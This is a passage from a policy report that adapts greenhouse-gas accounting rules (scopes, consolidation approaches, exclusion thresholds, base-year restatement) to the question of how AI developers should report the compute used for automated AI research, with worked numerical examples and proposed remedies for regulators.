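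A single total per investor also wouldn't be much use. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its total would combine parts of two competing developers' compute, and readers couldn't tell which developer was automating its research faster. According to GHG Protocol's July 2026 minutes, a working group member said that some existing frameworks require private equity firms to disclose more about the companies they own. A compute rule could likewise require investors to list each developer separately.

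It would be even more useful for the developer to report, for each large supplier, the accelerator-hours supplied and the percentage of the developer's shares that the supplier holds. In the example above, one line would read 600 million hours and 27 percent. This would show how much the developer depends on an investor for compute without implying that either number can be calculated from the other.

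### Cases where ownership and supply mix

#### Compute in exchange for shares

An investor gives a developer $400 million of cloud credits, enough for 100 million accelerator-hours at $4 each, in return for a 10 percent stake. The developer uses all 100 million hours for automated research, along with 200 million hours from other sources. Under equity share, the investor reports 10 percent of the 300 million hours, or 30 million, although it supplied 100 million.

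The investor's stake depends on how the two companies value the credits and the developer. If they had valued the developer at $8 billion instead of $4 billion, the same credits would have bought 5 percent, and the investor would have reported 15 million hours, even though the chips would have done the same work.

Timing causes a further mismatch. The developer might use up the credits in a year, but the investor keeps its shares until it sells them. In the second year, the investor could report 10 percent of the developer's compute without having supplied any of it.

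The developer should count the 100 million hours when it uses them, as if it had paid cash. It should classify them as direct or indirect compute based on who controls the work or on the contract's terms, not on the form of payment. It should also disclose that it paid for the hours in shares, since spending figures may leave them out.

#### An investor that does the research itself

Now the investor's own engineers and agents use 50 million accelerator-hours on the investor's machines to make the developer's next model run faster on the investor's chips. They give the results to the developer.

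Under equity share, the investor counts all 50 million hours because it owns the operation outright, and the developer counts none because it has no stake in the investor. This would be true even if the developer's staff chose every experiment, although under the workload reading of operational control the hours would then be the developer's direct compute.

If the investor's staff really choose the experiments, the hours should stay in the investor's direct compute. The developer should still report them as indirect compute when it has a right to the results. Otherwise it could make its automated research look smaller by asking an investor to take over some of the work. A developer that moved 50 million of its 200 million hours this way would report a 25 percent fall while still benefiting from the same experiments.

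A looser partnership would be harder to classify. The investor might do the work mainly to sell more chips, and the developer might be one of many customers that benefit. If the developer has a right to receive the results before other customers, or to set the project's goals, that would be a reasonable sign that the work belongs in its report. Work on an improvement that the investor publishes for everyone probably doesn't belong there.

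#### An investor that uses the developer's models

Investors can also be competitors. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence independently. An investor with such rights could use a developer's models to automate research on the investor's own models.

Suppose an investor owns 27 percent of a developer and uses the developer's models as agents in its own research. The agents launch experiments that take 90 million accelerator-hours on the investor's machines, and their inference takes another 10 million on the developer's machines. Under equity share, the investor counts 92.7 million of these hours, which is all 90 million on its own machines plus 27 percent of the 10 million on the developer's. If it ran the models on its own machines instead, it would count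 all 100 million, even though the research would be the same.

The developer would own 10 million hours of inference that served someone else's research. Those hours shouldn't count as its internal automated research, because the developer didn't set the task or receive the results. If the investor agreed to share what it learned, the developer should report some of the 100 million hours as indirect compute, and the two companies would have to state which experiments the agreement covered. The ownership stake wouldn't help decide which hours to include, since the investor could hold 27 percent of the developer whether or not it shared any results.

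## Direct and indirect use: what scopes 2 and 3 would mean for compute

Whichever test a developer uses to set its boundary, some of the compute behind its research is likely to fall outside it. Companies have the same problem with emissions, and the GHG Protocol deals with it through scopes 2 and 3. These scopes add separate figures for emissions that a company helps to cause elsewhere, without changing which emissions count as its own.

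### One tonne in two reports

A company controls its direct emissions but can only influence its indirect ones, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*. If companies reported only direct emissions, a bakery could replace its gas ovens with electric ones and report almost no emissions, even if the electricity came from a coal plant.

Suppose a gas-fired power station emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells all its electricity to one factory. The station reports the 400 tonnes in scope 1, and the factory reports the same 400 tonnes in scope 2. This overlap is deliberate, but adding the two figures would give 800 tonnes, twice the actual emissions, so anyone calculating emissions across companies has to total each scope separately.

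Both companies report the emissions because each can reduce them. The station can burn gas more efficiently, and the factory can use less electricity. If the factory cuts its use by 10 percent and the station has no other customers, both figures fall by 40 tonnes.

### Producers and consumers of compute

Cloud companies and developers have a similar relationship. The scheme below adapts scope 2 to accelerator-hours, though GHG Protocol has not proposed it. Each company would fill in two columns:

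- **Compute produced:** the accelerator-hours available on chips that the company operates, no matter who uses them.
- **Compute consumed:** the accelerator-hours used by jobs that the company directs, no matter who operates the chips.

Take the earlier cloud company, whose chips provide 72 million hours a month. The developer's jobs use 43.2 million of those hours, other customers use 18 million, and the cloud company's own researchers use 3.6 million. The developer also has a small site of its own that provides 10 million hours, all of which it uses. In millions of accelerator-hours:

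| Company | Produced | Consumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company | 72 | 3.6 |
| Developer | 10 | 53.2 |
| Other customers | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 82 | 74.8 |

The difference of 7.2 million hours is idle time. The two columns follow the facility and workload readings of operational control, so a regulator would get both totals instead of choosing one. The boundary rule would determine whether the developer's 43.2 million rented hours count as direct or indirect compute, but they would appear in its consumed column either way.

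This way, a developer that rents all its compute could no longer report zero, and the cloud company would not need to find out which of its customers' jobs are automated research. Only the developer would have to divide its consumed hours by purpose, and the cloud company's records would still provide a check.

The comparison with electricity is limited because the work done in an accelerator-hour depends on the chip, while a megawatt-hour does the same work whichever plant generated it. Accelerator-hours therefore need converting to a common chip type, and the right conversion factor can depend on the job. If chip B does 2.5 times the work of chip A in training and four times the work in inference, the cloud company and the developer could convert the same hours differently and report figures that don't match. Both should also report the unconverted hours for each type of chip.

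Compute is also metered differently from electricity. A factory normally has an electricity meter on its own premises and can compare it with the bill. The seller usually meters compute, and often bills for the time it made chips available, whether or not the customer used them. A developer that runs its own scheduler has a second set of records, but a customer of a managed service may have only the bill.

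In one respect compute is easier. The factory's meter records megawatt-hours, not tonnes, so the factory needs an emission factor, which is the amount emitted per unit of electricity:

scope 2 emissions = electricity used × emission factor

A developer that rents chips by the hour already buys compute in the unit it has to report. It needs a conversion factor only when it buys in another unit, such as tokens.

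#### Losses and resale

Power lines lose some electricity between the station and the factory. Under GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, the end user reports the emissions from generating this lost electricity in scope 3 rather than scope 2. Idle chips are the nearest equivalent in compute. If the developer has reserved particular chips that nobody else can use, it makes sense for the developer to report their idle hours on a separate line. In a shared pool, the cloud company should report the idle hours because it decides how much spare capacity to keep.

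Under the same standard, energy retailers report the emissions from electricity they buy and resell to end users. A compute reseller neither operates the chips nor directs the jobs, so both of its columns would be empty. A third column for resold compute hours would let a regulator trace the compute from the operator to the user.

### Contracts and meters

Companies have to report scope 2 emissions in two ways if they have the contractual information. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based figure depends on which electricity the company has contracted to buy. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, and buys certificates showing that a solar farm generated the same amount of electricity. Its location-based figure is 400 tonnes and its market-based figure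 is zero.

#### The dispute over hourly matching

Companies can currently match certificates to electricity use over a year, so solar power generated at noon can cover electricity used at midnight. From October 2025 to January 2026, GHG Protocol held a consultation on requiring large organizations to match the two hour by hour. The proposal also required that the clean electricity could plausibly reach where the company uses power, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

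The effect can be large. Suppose a factory uses one megawatt-hour in every hour of the day and buys 24 megawatt-hours of certificates from a solar farm that generates three megawatt-hours in each of eight hours. Annual matching covers all 24. Hourly matching counts only the smaller of use and generation in each hour:

matched electricity = sum, over all hours, of min(electricity used, certificates generated)

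This gives eight megawatt-hours, and the factory has to report emissions for the other 16.

Most respondents disliked the idea. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives these results, leaving out neutral ratings here:

| Respondents | Ratings | Support | Low or no support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 45% |
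| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

Companies gave nearly half of the ratings and would bear most of the cost, so the overall result isn't a neutral measure of expert opinion. The software providers may be enthusiastic partly because they would sell the tools.

Among opponents, 87 percent worried that the requirement could discourage companies from buying clean energy voluntarily, and 86 percent objected to the administrative burden. Among supporters, 96 percent thought hourly matching would better reflect how grids operate, and 82 percent thought it would create price signals for the times and places where renewable power is scarce.

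The underlying disagreement is about what the market-based figure should measure. Many respondents thought it already measures purchasing accurately and so needs no physical link to the electricity a company uses. Others wanted it to reflect when and where the company uses power. A more precise calculation can't settle this, because the two groups want to measure different quantities.

In July 2026, the Independent Standards Board asked for further work on several market-based approaches. Some organizations are moving to hourly data anyway. New rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which validates companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation in each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean energy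 by the hour, as *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes.

#### Contracted and used hours

Compute has no equivalent of a solar certificate and probably doesn't need one. The lesson from greenhouse gas reporting is that contracted capacity and metered use are different quantities and need separate figures.

Suppose a developer reserves 20,000 chips for a year, or about 175 million accelerator-hours, and its jobs use 120 million. The reserved hours show how much research the developer could do at short notice, and the used hours show how much computing it did. Reporting only the 175 million would make a developer with idle chips look as active as one that kept every chip busy, while reporting only the 120 million would hide the fact that it could increase its research by almost half without signing another contract.

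The developer also shouldn't subtract one quantity from the other. If it sublets 30 million of its unused hours, its own use is still 120 million, not 90 million. GHG Protocol (2026) similarly advises companies that want to adopt its planned reporting structure early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without netting one against another.

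### The scope 3 categories

Scope 3 has eight upstream categories, for emissions from what a company buys, and seven downstream categories, for emissions from what it sells. GHG Protocol designed the 15 categories so that one company never counts the same emissions in two of them.

Many have no useful counterpart for compute. Employee commuting is an obvious example. The category for the use of sold products does have one, because a developer's customers use compute when they run its models, but the total would mostly describe the customers' work. These four are more relevant:

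| Category | Compute counterpart | What the developer would usually know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Calls to another developer's model, contractors' experiments, generated data | Tokens, prices and what it received |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | Rented chips outside its boundary | Chip type, number and hours |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Its own chips, rented to others | Hours rented, but rarely their purpose |
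| 15. Investments | Compute used by companies it partly owns | Whatever its rights as a shareholder let it see |

#### Calls to another developer's model

When a developer's agents use a competitor's model through an API, the bill shows how many tokens they used but not how many chips it took to process them. The developer can estimate the hours with a factor:

accelerator-hours = tokens ÷ tokens processed per accelerator-hour

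Suppose the agents use a trillion tokens in a month. This takes 200,000 accelerator-hours if the supplier processes five million tokens per accelerator-hour, but a million accelerator-hours if it processes only one million. The developer may not know which figure is closer, because throughput depends on the model's size, the chips and how many requests the supplier handles at once.

The bill can provide a rough upper limit on the compute used. If the trillion tokens cost $3 million and the supplier's chips cost at least $3 an hour each to run, the supplier can't have used more than a million chip-hours without selling at a loss. The limit may not hold when suppliers are competing for customers, because they may be willing to sell at a loss.

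It would be better for model suppliers to publish a compute-per-token factor for each model, as electricity suppliers do for emissions. Model suppliers might refuse, since the factor would give competitors a good idea of their costs. A regulator could collect the factors in confidence and convert the tokens to compute itself.

#### Contractors and data suppliers

A contractor that runs experiments for a developer should know how many hours they took, so the developer can ask for the number in the contract. If it didn't ask, it might instead count a share of the contractor's total compute based on revenue. GHG Protocol's working group on scope 3 is wary of the equivalent shortcut for emissions. GHG Protocol's March draft would let a company use a share of a supplier's company-wide total only if the supplier's business is homogeneous. The same restriction would suit compute. If a contractor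 earns half its revenue from writing reports and half from training models, a revenue share would badly overstate the hours used for the report customers and understate those used for the training customers.

Data suppliers vary more in how much compute they use. A set of examples written by people may involve almost no compute, while a set of the same size generated by AI agents may involve a lot. The developer can count the tokens in the finished data, but only the supplier can say how many it generated and threw away. It may have generated ten times as many as it delivered.

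#### Leases and investments

The developer has much better data on rented chips that the lease rules leave outside its boundary. It has the bills and often the scheduler logs, so it should report measured hours instead of estimates.

The hours on chips that the developer rents to other companies are used for those companies' work. They shouldn't count toward the developer's automated research, but listing them would help explain why the developer produces more compute than it consumes.

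Investments are harder to report because a developer needs to know the other company's total compute before it can calculate its share. A developer with a seat on the company's board can probably find out the total, but one with a 2 percent stake may know only what is public. In that case, naming the company and the size of the stake would be more useful than guessing the company's compute.

The GHG Protocol draft also adds a sixteenth category, mostly optional, for activities such as licensing that a company earns money from without buying, selling or owning them. A developer that licensed its model's weights to a partner could report the partner's compute in an equivalent category. The developer would probably know its license revenue but not the partner's compute hours, unless the license required the partner to report them.

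#### Showing how good the numbers are

A total that mixes billing records with guesses is hard to interpret. The March draft would require companies to break down their scope 3 emissions by the type of data behind them, an idea that 80 percent of the working group's members supported. GHG Protocol is still deciding on the tiers, but at least one option would let companies mark some or all of their emissions as "unclassified".

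A compute rule could use four tiers: hours from logs or bills, hours reported by a supplier, hours converted from tokens, and hours estimated from spending. It should leave out the unclassified tier, because a developer that has produced a number knows how it did so. A developer that couldn't produce a number should say so.

### Compute embodied in a model

A developer can also acquire a finished model by buying one or by downloading weights that another company has released. The developer then benefits from the large amount of compute someone else used to train it.

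Scope 3 has a clear rule for the equivalent emissions. The GHG Protocol requires a company to count all the emissions associated with goods it buys or otherwise acquires, from the extraction of raw materials up to the point of purchase. The company reports them for the year it acquires the goods, even if the emissions occurred earlier.

For a model, the figure would often have to be an estimate. A common approximation for the main training run of a language model is:

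training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. On the chips assumed earlier, which perform about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, that is roughly 4.4 million accelerator-hours. The approximation leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and later reinforcement learning, any of which could be large. It also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models don't.

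#### For counting it

If embodied compute doesn't count, a developer can make its research look smaller by acquiring models instead of training them. Suppose it downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, spends 200,000 hours adapting it and uses it to run experiments. It would report 200,000 hours for the model, while a competitor that built the same research agent from scratch would report 4.6 million.

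An investor could also run some of the developer's experiments, or train a model to the developer's specifications and hand it over.

#### For leaving it out

The best argument against counting a downloaded model's training compute is that copying a model takes almost no compute. When a carmaker buys another tonne of steel, somebody has to make it, but a thousand companies can download the same model without anyone training it again. If each of them reported the 4.4 million hours of training, the total would be 4.4 billion hours, a thousand times the training that took place.

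Timing is also a problem, because a regulator that wants to know how quickly AI research is becoming automated needs to see current activity. A developer that downloaded a two-year-old model in March would report a jump of 4.4 million hours that month, even if it never used the model.

Deciding how far back to count is also hard. The downloaded model may have learned from data generated by an earlier model, which had its own training run. The emissions rule for purchased goods covers emissions back to the mine, but with models each step back would add another estimate to the last one.

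It seems best to treat the two cases differently. If a company trains a model at a developer's request, the training is a purchased service, and the developer should count all the hours as indirect compute. If the developer acquires a model available to anyone, it should name the model and give its estimated training compute outside the total. The GHG Protocol draft would similarly have companies report required and optional scope 3 emissions as separate figures.

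### What the exclusion limits would allow

No company can measure everything, so a reporting rule has to allow some omissions. At present a company may leave out emissions if it discloses and justifies the exclusion. Members of GHG Protocol's working group on the Corporate Standard worried that this rule was too subjective. The December draft would instead limit exclusions to 1 percent of a company's scope 1 emissions, 1 percent of its scope 2 emissions and 5 percent of its required scope 3 emissions. A separate working group is still reviewing the scope 2 limit.

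The company would have to estimate its total emissions, using any method, to show that the exclusions were small enough. It would also have to disclose and justify them. GHG Protocol's reason for not requiring the company to report everything it estimates is that an auditor who found one unreported source, however tiny, would then have to conclude that the company had broken the rules. The same would be true of compute. A developer might have hundreds of workstations with a single AI chip each, and a rule that required it to report every hour of use would be almost impossible to follow.

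However, 1 percent of a large developer's compute is a lot. A developer that uses 500 million accelerator-hours of direct compute in a year could omit 5 million, which is more than the estimated amount used to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

The limit also depends on the scope. Suppose another developer rents a billion chip-hours from cloud companies. It could omit 10 million of them if a compute rule treated rented hours like purchased electricity, but 50 million if the rule treated them like other scope 3 purchases. Those 50 million hours are about 70 percent of what a training run of 10^26 operations would need. A developer would then have good reason to prefer contracts that put its rented chips in scope 3.

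A small share of a developer's compute can also matter a great deal. Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally, so an emissions report loses very little information when a company leaves out its smallest sources. But suppose the developer with 500 million hours uses 4 million of them for automated research. If the 1 percent limit applied to its total compute, it could leave out all of its automated research and still comply. A limit for this purpose should apply to the automated research hours alone, which would allow the developer to omit 40,000 of them.

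Even then, a developer could omit its agents' inference, which may use far less than 1 percent as many hours as their experiments. That inference is some of the best evidence that AI systems are doing the work. A compute rule could prevent this by applying the limit separately to inference, experiments and training runs.

Allowing any estimation method also lets a developer use a low estimate to justify leaving hours out. Suppose the trillion tokens from the competitor's model are the only part of a developer's indirect compute that it wants to leave out, and the rest comes to 10 million hours. An estimate of 200,000 hours puts the tokens at about 2 percent of the total, within a 5 percent limit, while an estimate of a million hours puts them at about 9 percent, over the limit. A developer that can't tell which estimate is right should have to use the higher one when deciding whether it may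 leave the hours out.

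## Double counting, omissions and moves across the boundary

Exclusion limits apply to hours that a company knowingly leaves out. But when two companies choose different consolidation approaches, the same hours can also be left out of both reports or counted in both, even if each company follows the rules correctly.

### One cluster in two reports

Suppose a cloud company owns a cluster and rents it to a developer under an operating lease. The developer's jobs use 100 million accelerator-hours in a year. The GHG Protocol's current lease rules let each company choose its own approach. GHG Protocol has not applied them to compute, but extending them gives four possible results, in millions of accelerator-hours of direct compute:

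| Owner's approach | User's approach | Owner reports | User reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational control | Operational control | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Financial control | Financial control | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Financial control | Operational control | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Operational control | Financial control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cluster does the same work in every row, and neither company breaks a rule. Equity share gives the same results as financial control here.

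When the owners of a joint venture use different reporting approaches, part of its emissions can be omitted or counted twice. *Boundaries Matter* (2021), by ISS ESG, a firm that sells emissions data to investors, describes a facility that company A operates. A owns 30 percent of it and company B owns 70 percent. If A uses equity share and B uses operational control, 70 percent of the emissions appear in neither report. If they swap approaches, A reports 100 percent and B reports 70 percent, so 70 percent is counted twice.

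Mismatches could be fairly common. According to XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard setter, about 2 percent of companies worldwide use equity share and 23 percent use financial control. If the other 75 percent use operational control, and owners and users choose independently, about 38 percent of pairs would be mismatched (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The real rate is probably lower, since companies in the same country and industry tend to make similar choices.

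### Voluntary reports and industry totals

WBCSD, one of GHG Protocol's two conveners, accepted in the 2004 standard that double counting may not matter in voluntary reports if companies adequately disclose their approach. For example, an investor reading a cloud company's report wants to know about that company's risks, which are the same whether or not a customer also reports the same tonnes of emissions.

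Countries usually calculate their national emissions from national economic data rather than by adding up company reports, so overlaps between companies don't affect the result. The 2004 text is stricter about double counting in emissions trading, where two companies can't both own the same tonne, and in some mandatory government programs. According to the text, governments will use operational control in most cases, because the operator normally has to comply with the law.

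A regulator adding up compute across an industry risks double counting, as a trading scheme does. Suppose the cloud company and the developer both use financial control in one year, and the developer switches to operational control the next. Both now report the same hours, so the total rises from 100 million to 200 million accelerator-hours, and the regulator might conclude that the industry had doubled its computing. Chip sales would provide a rough check on total capacity, but not on how much of it went to automated research.

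With thousands of small clusters, double counts and omissions might roughly cancel out. But a few very large clusters could supply much of the compute for AI research, and then a single mismatch could badly distort the total. Disclosing the approach doesn't solve this, because the regulator would know that a mismatch was possible but not which hours it affected.

### What emissions research has found

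#### Different totals for the same company

Some oil companies publish their emissions under two approaches, which makes it possible to compare them directly. ISS ESG looked at the 15 largest emitters in the industry and gave these figures for scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2020, in millions of tonnes:

| Company | Equity share | Operational control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | 107 | 72 |
| Woodside | 3.6 | 9.2 |

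Under equity share, Shell's total was 49 percent higher and TotalEnergies's was 41 percent higher, while Woodside's was 61 percent lower. BP and Chevron had almost the same total either way. The effect depends on whether a company mostly owns shares in sites that others run or mostly runs sites that others own. Shell and Woodside each based their net-zero targets on the approach that gave the lower total. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a compute rule that let developers choose the approach would allow them to do the same.

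#### Changes of approach

*Accounting for Carbon Emissions* (Kasperzak, Kureljusic and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of which boundary approach companies choose. It uses companies' answers to CDP questionnaires for 2009 to 2019, covering 3,830 firms in 67 countries. The proportion of firms using operational control rose by more than half over the period, to over three quarters, while the proportion using equity share fell from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

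In 2019, more than 85 percent of US firms used operational control, compared with 31 percent of Japanese firms. About two thirds of Japanese firms used financial control. A US developer that rents from a Japanese company could therefore easily be using a different control rule from its supplier.

Among the 311 firms that answered in all 11 years, 45 percent changed approach at least once and 11 percent more than once. Anyone tracking emissions from the firms that changed would have needed to separate the effects of the new method from changes in the firms' activity.

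Average reported emissions fell by a third over the period, while a weighted average of emissions in the firms' countries rose by 3.7 percent. Kasperzak and colleagues suggest that the move to operational control might explain part of the difference, because it usually gives a lower figure than financial control. They call this speculation, and the comparison can't show whether they're right, because the mix of firms in the sample changed from year to year.

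#### Ventures that someone else operates

Under operational control, a company leaves out ventures it partly owns but doesn't run. This omission is large in oil and gas. International oil companies get an average of 50 percent of their equity production (their share of output as owners) from such ventures, according to EDF, an environmental advocacy group. EDF's *Emission Omission* estimates that joint ventures of all kinds account for 70 to 90 percent of the large listed companies' oil and gas production assets, while most of those companies' emissions targets cover only some of the ventures. EDF's *Joint Ventures Mask Global Oil & Gas Emissions Risk* found that the methane commitments of eight major companies left out facilities the companies owned but didn't operate.

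The operator may report these emissions, but if it publishes nothing, they appear in no report. Compute could go unreported in the same way if a developer did half its research at a laboratory run by an exempt or foreign partner.

#### Selling and outsourcing

The best recent evidence on moves across the boundary comes from *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025), a *Journal of Finance* study of sales of polluting plants. The study used US Environmental Protection Agency data to follow the plants after they were sold (Gies College of Business, 2025). Companies responded to environmental pressure by selling plants to buyers that faced less of it. Pollution didn't fall after the sales, but the sellers got better environmental, social and governance ratings and lower compliance costs.

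The buyers also tended to be the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint venture partners. According to an earlier manuscript of the study, the market lets firms "redraw their boundaries" without real consequences for pollution. The study shows that companies under pressure sometimes move an activity to a business partner instead of reducing it, and AI developers have plenty of partners that could take over a cluster. The study measured industrial pollution rather than corporate carbon totals, so it doesn't show how often companies sell plants to improve an emissions report.

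Outsourced emissions can still appear in a company's report if it includes scope 3. The 2004 standard describes DHL Express Nordic, a transport company whose subcontractors did most of the driving. Its scope 1 and 2 emissions came to 7,317 tonnes, and its scope 3 emissions were 327,634 tonnes, or 98 percent of the total.

Many companies report scope 3 emissions poorly. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) compared 56 technology companies' own reports with their CDP answers, then filled gaps using the typical emissions of similar companies. It estimated that the corporate reports left out 391 million tonnes a year, about half of the companies' total emissions.

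The entire gap was in scope 3, partly because Klaaßen and Stoll assumed that scopes 1 and 2 were complete. They also did not lower incomplete figures that were already above the typical level, which probably raised the estimate somewhat. Even if the true gap were half as large, hours that a developer moved from direct to indirect compute would be at considerable risk of going unreported.

### Restating earlier years

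Companies usually measure progress against a base year, an earlier year for which they have reliable data. If a company sells a factory, its reported emissions fall even though the factory keeps running. The 2004 standard therefore requires the company to recalculate its base-year emissions when a purchase, sale or merger significantly affects them.

In one of the standard's examples, a company has three units that each emit 25 tonnes in the base year, for a total of 75. Each unit's emissions grow to 30 tonnes, and the company then sells one unit. It now reports 60 tonnes, an apparent fall of 15. If the company also removes the sold unit from the base year, that year's total becomes 50 tonnes, and emissions have risen by 10.

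Companies don't recalculate base-year emissions for ordinary growth or decline, including opening and closing sites, because those change how much reaches the atmosphere. They also don't add a purchased operation to a base year in which it didn't exist. This exception could matter a lot in AI, where a cluster or laboratory may be only a year old. Its compute hours would appear as growth in the buyer's report. The industry's compute did grow by those hours, but the report would overstate how much the buyer's existing teams had expanded.

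#### Shifts between scopes

Outsourcing is different because the emissions can move from scope 1 to scope 2 or 3 without leaving the report. Under the 2004 text, a company that reports the relevant indirect emissions doesn't recalculate its base year for outsourcing, unless it tracks each scope separately against its own base year. Without recalculation, only the total remains comparable with the base year.

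GHG Protocol may change this. In August 2026 it polled the working group on applying such shifts to base-year emissions as well. Of 36 members, 19 supported requiring this, 11 supported recommending it, three were opposed and three abstained, according to the group's minutes.

Members raised several practical problems. A company may not have recorded the outsourced activity separately in the base year. It could move the old figure as originally calculated, or work out what the figure would have been if a supplier had done the work then. Scope 1 data are generally better than scope 3 data, so data quality can change when emissions move between the two. One member warned that recalculation can add significant assurance costs, and another pointed out that companies following IFRS guidance should not restate earlier emissions for structural changes.

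For compute, the case for restating is stronger than these objections suggest. A developer that keeps its scheduler logs can usually separate one research program from another, and counting accelerator-hours doesn't require a new emission factor when the work moves to a supplier. Without a restatement, readers who care about direct compute would see a fall that never happened.

#### A move in the middle of the year

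Suppose a compute rule uses the facility reading of operational control, so a developer's direct compute consists of the hours on machines it runs. In year 1, the developer spends 40 million accelerator-hours on program A and 60 million on program B, all on its own machines. In year 2, program A uses 44 million and program B uses 72 million, spread evenly over the year. On 1 July of year 2, the developer moves program B to a partner's machines. In millions of accelerator-hours:

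| Method | Year 1 direct | Year 1 indirect | Year 2 direct | Year 2 indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restatement | 100 | 0 | 80 | 36 |
| Restated for the whole year | 40 | 60 | 44 | 72 |
| Restated from 1 July only | 70 | 30 | 80 | 36 |

Without restatement, direct compute falls by 20 percent, even though the developer's automated research grew by 16 percent, from 100 million to 116 million hours. With whole-year restatement, direct compute rises by 10 percent and indirect compute by 20 percent, which matches the growth of the two programs.

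The 2004 standard recommends the whole-year method because the company has to recalculate only once. With the part-year method, the developer would have to recalculate its year 1 figures again in year 3, when program B ran on the partner's machines for all 12 months. But the whole-year figures for year 2 are partly fictional, because the developer actually used 80 million hours on its own machines.

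GHG Protocol's experts have disagreed about when companies should recalculate their emissions after a change. GHG Protocol's *CS TWG Subgroup 1 Meeting 12* (2026) records a view from March that recalculating part of a year wasn't worth the burden. One member replied that it might be more intuitive for people who read emissions alongside financial information. Four of 13 members fully supported a recommendation to recalculate in the year of the change. By August, 26 of 31 members of the full working group did. The August draft recommends recalculating for the whole year but would also let companies recalculate only for the part of the year after the change or wait until the following year.

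A developer should probably publish both the hours as they occurred and the whole-year restatement. The 2004 standard allows companies to report both original and recalculated figures. A regulator needs the original figures to know who was running which machines on a particular date, and the restated ones to see the trend.

Under the workload reading, the developer wouldn't need to restate its figures after the move if it still chose the experiments, because its direct compute would be 100 million hours in year 1 and 116 million in year 2. It would need to restate them only if the partner took over directing program B.

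#### A developer that is bought

Suppose a technology company used 50 million accelerator-hours for automated research in year 1. At the start of year 3, it buys a developer that used 100 million in year 1. In year 3 the buyer's original teams use 55 million hours and the developer uses 120 million, so the group reports 175 million. Its compute use seems to have grown by 250 percent from the original 50 million, but it grew by about 17 percent if the base year is restated to 150 million to include the developer's hours.

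Restating earlier figures corrects the group's trend, but readers would need separate figures for each unit to see that the developer's hours rose by 20 percent and the original teams' hours by 10 percent.

If the buyer doesn't have the developer's old records, the August draft recommends an estimate, preferably made by scaling recent figures back to the base year. This could work badly for automated research, which can grow much faster than the company doing it. Suppose a laboratory's use doubled each year for two years, from 10 million hours to 40 million, while its staff grew by a quarter. Scaling by staff numbers would put the starting figure at 32 million and hide most of the growth. The draft also lets a company choose a new base year or acknowledge that it hasn't recalculated. Choosing a new base year shortens the record, but it is more honest than a poor estimate.

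#### How large a change has to be

Companies currently decide for themselves what counts as a significant change. In August, 24 of 35 members supported a recommended maximum threshold of 5 percent of the emissions in a scope, and six opposed it. One opponent noted that a smaller error could still determine whether a company had met a target.

A developer could also move 4 percent of its compute to partners each year and stay under the threshold. After five years, it would have moved nearly a fifth of its original compute (1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 0.18). The 2004 text counts the combined effect of small changes, and a compute rule would need to do the same.

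### Remedies and their costs

#### One mandatory approach

The simplest way to prevent mismatches is to require every company to use the same approach. In the cluster example, the total is 100 million hours as long as the owner and user use the same approach, whichever it is. GHG Protocol (2025) listed requiring a single approach as an option for its revision, to make reports more consistent and comparable, but its current draft still allows two.

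The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* criticizes the Corporate Standard for offering "enormous flexibility" instead of explaining why a company should be responsible for particular emissions. It argues that allocation rules should follow from the purpose of the report. By that reasoning, a compute regulator that wants to know who is doing automated research would choose the approach that best identifies the company directing the work.

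Requiring a single approach would be expensive for companies that use a different one for their emissions reports or financial accounts. According to GHG Protocol, members at the July meeting who had reported under two approaches said they had to reclassify many emissions between scopes. A single approach also wouldn't help when the law doesn't cover one of the two companies. If the rule assigned the hours to a foreign cloud company that didn't have to report, those hours would still be missing from the reports.

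#### Matching statements

A regulator could instead require suppliers and customers to report the same transactions. A cloud company would list the hours of compute it supplied to each developer, and each developer would list the hours it received from each supplier, regardless of whether it classified them as direct or indirect. Tax authorities do something similar when they compare employers' wage reports with employees' tax returns.

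In the cluster example, both statements would show 100 million hours. If both companies classified the hours as direct, the regulator would subtract 100 million from the total of 200 million. If neither did, the regulator would add 100 million. It could therefore calculate a correct total even if the companies used different approaches.

Differences between the statements would also help the regulator check them, just as billing data can help to check scheduler logs. The regulator could ask for an explanation of any difference, and the developer would struggle to omit an entire cluster without the supplier's help.

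Simple arithmetic checks can find serious errors. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) checked whether the parts of scope 1 emissions added up to the stated total in the CDP reports of 33 oil and gas companies from 2010 to 2019. One company reported a total of 24.5 million tonnes, but the parts added up to 37.0 million.

Matching requires the two companies to use the same dates, units and names for each cluster. Resellers make this harder, because the company that runs the chips may not know the final customer. The statements would reveal how much each developer buys from each supplier, so companies would probably want them kept confidential. Matching also wouldn't show whether a developer had described automated research as something else.

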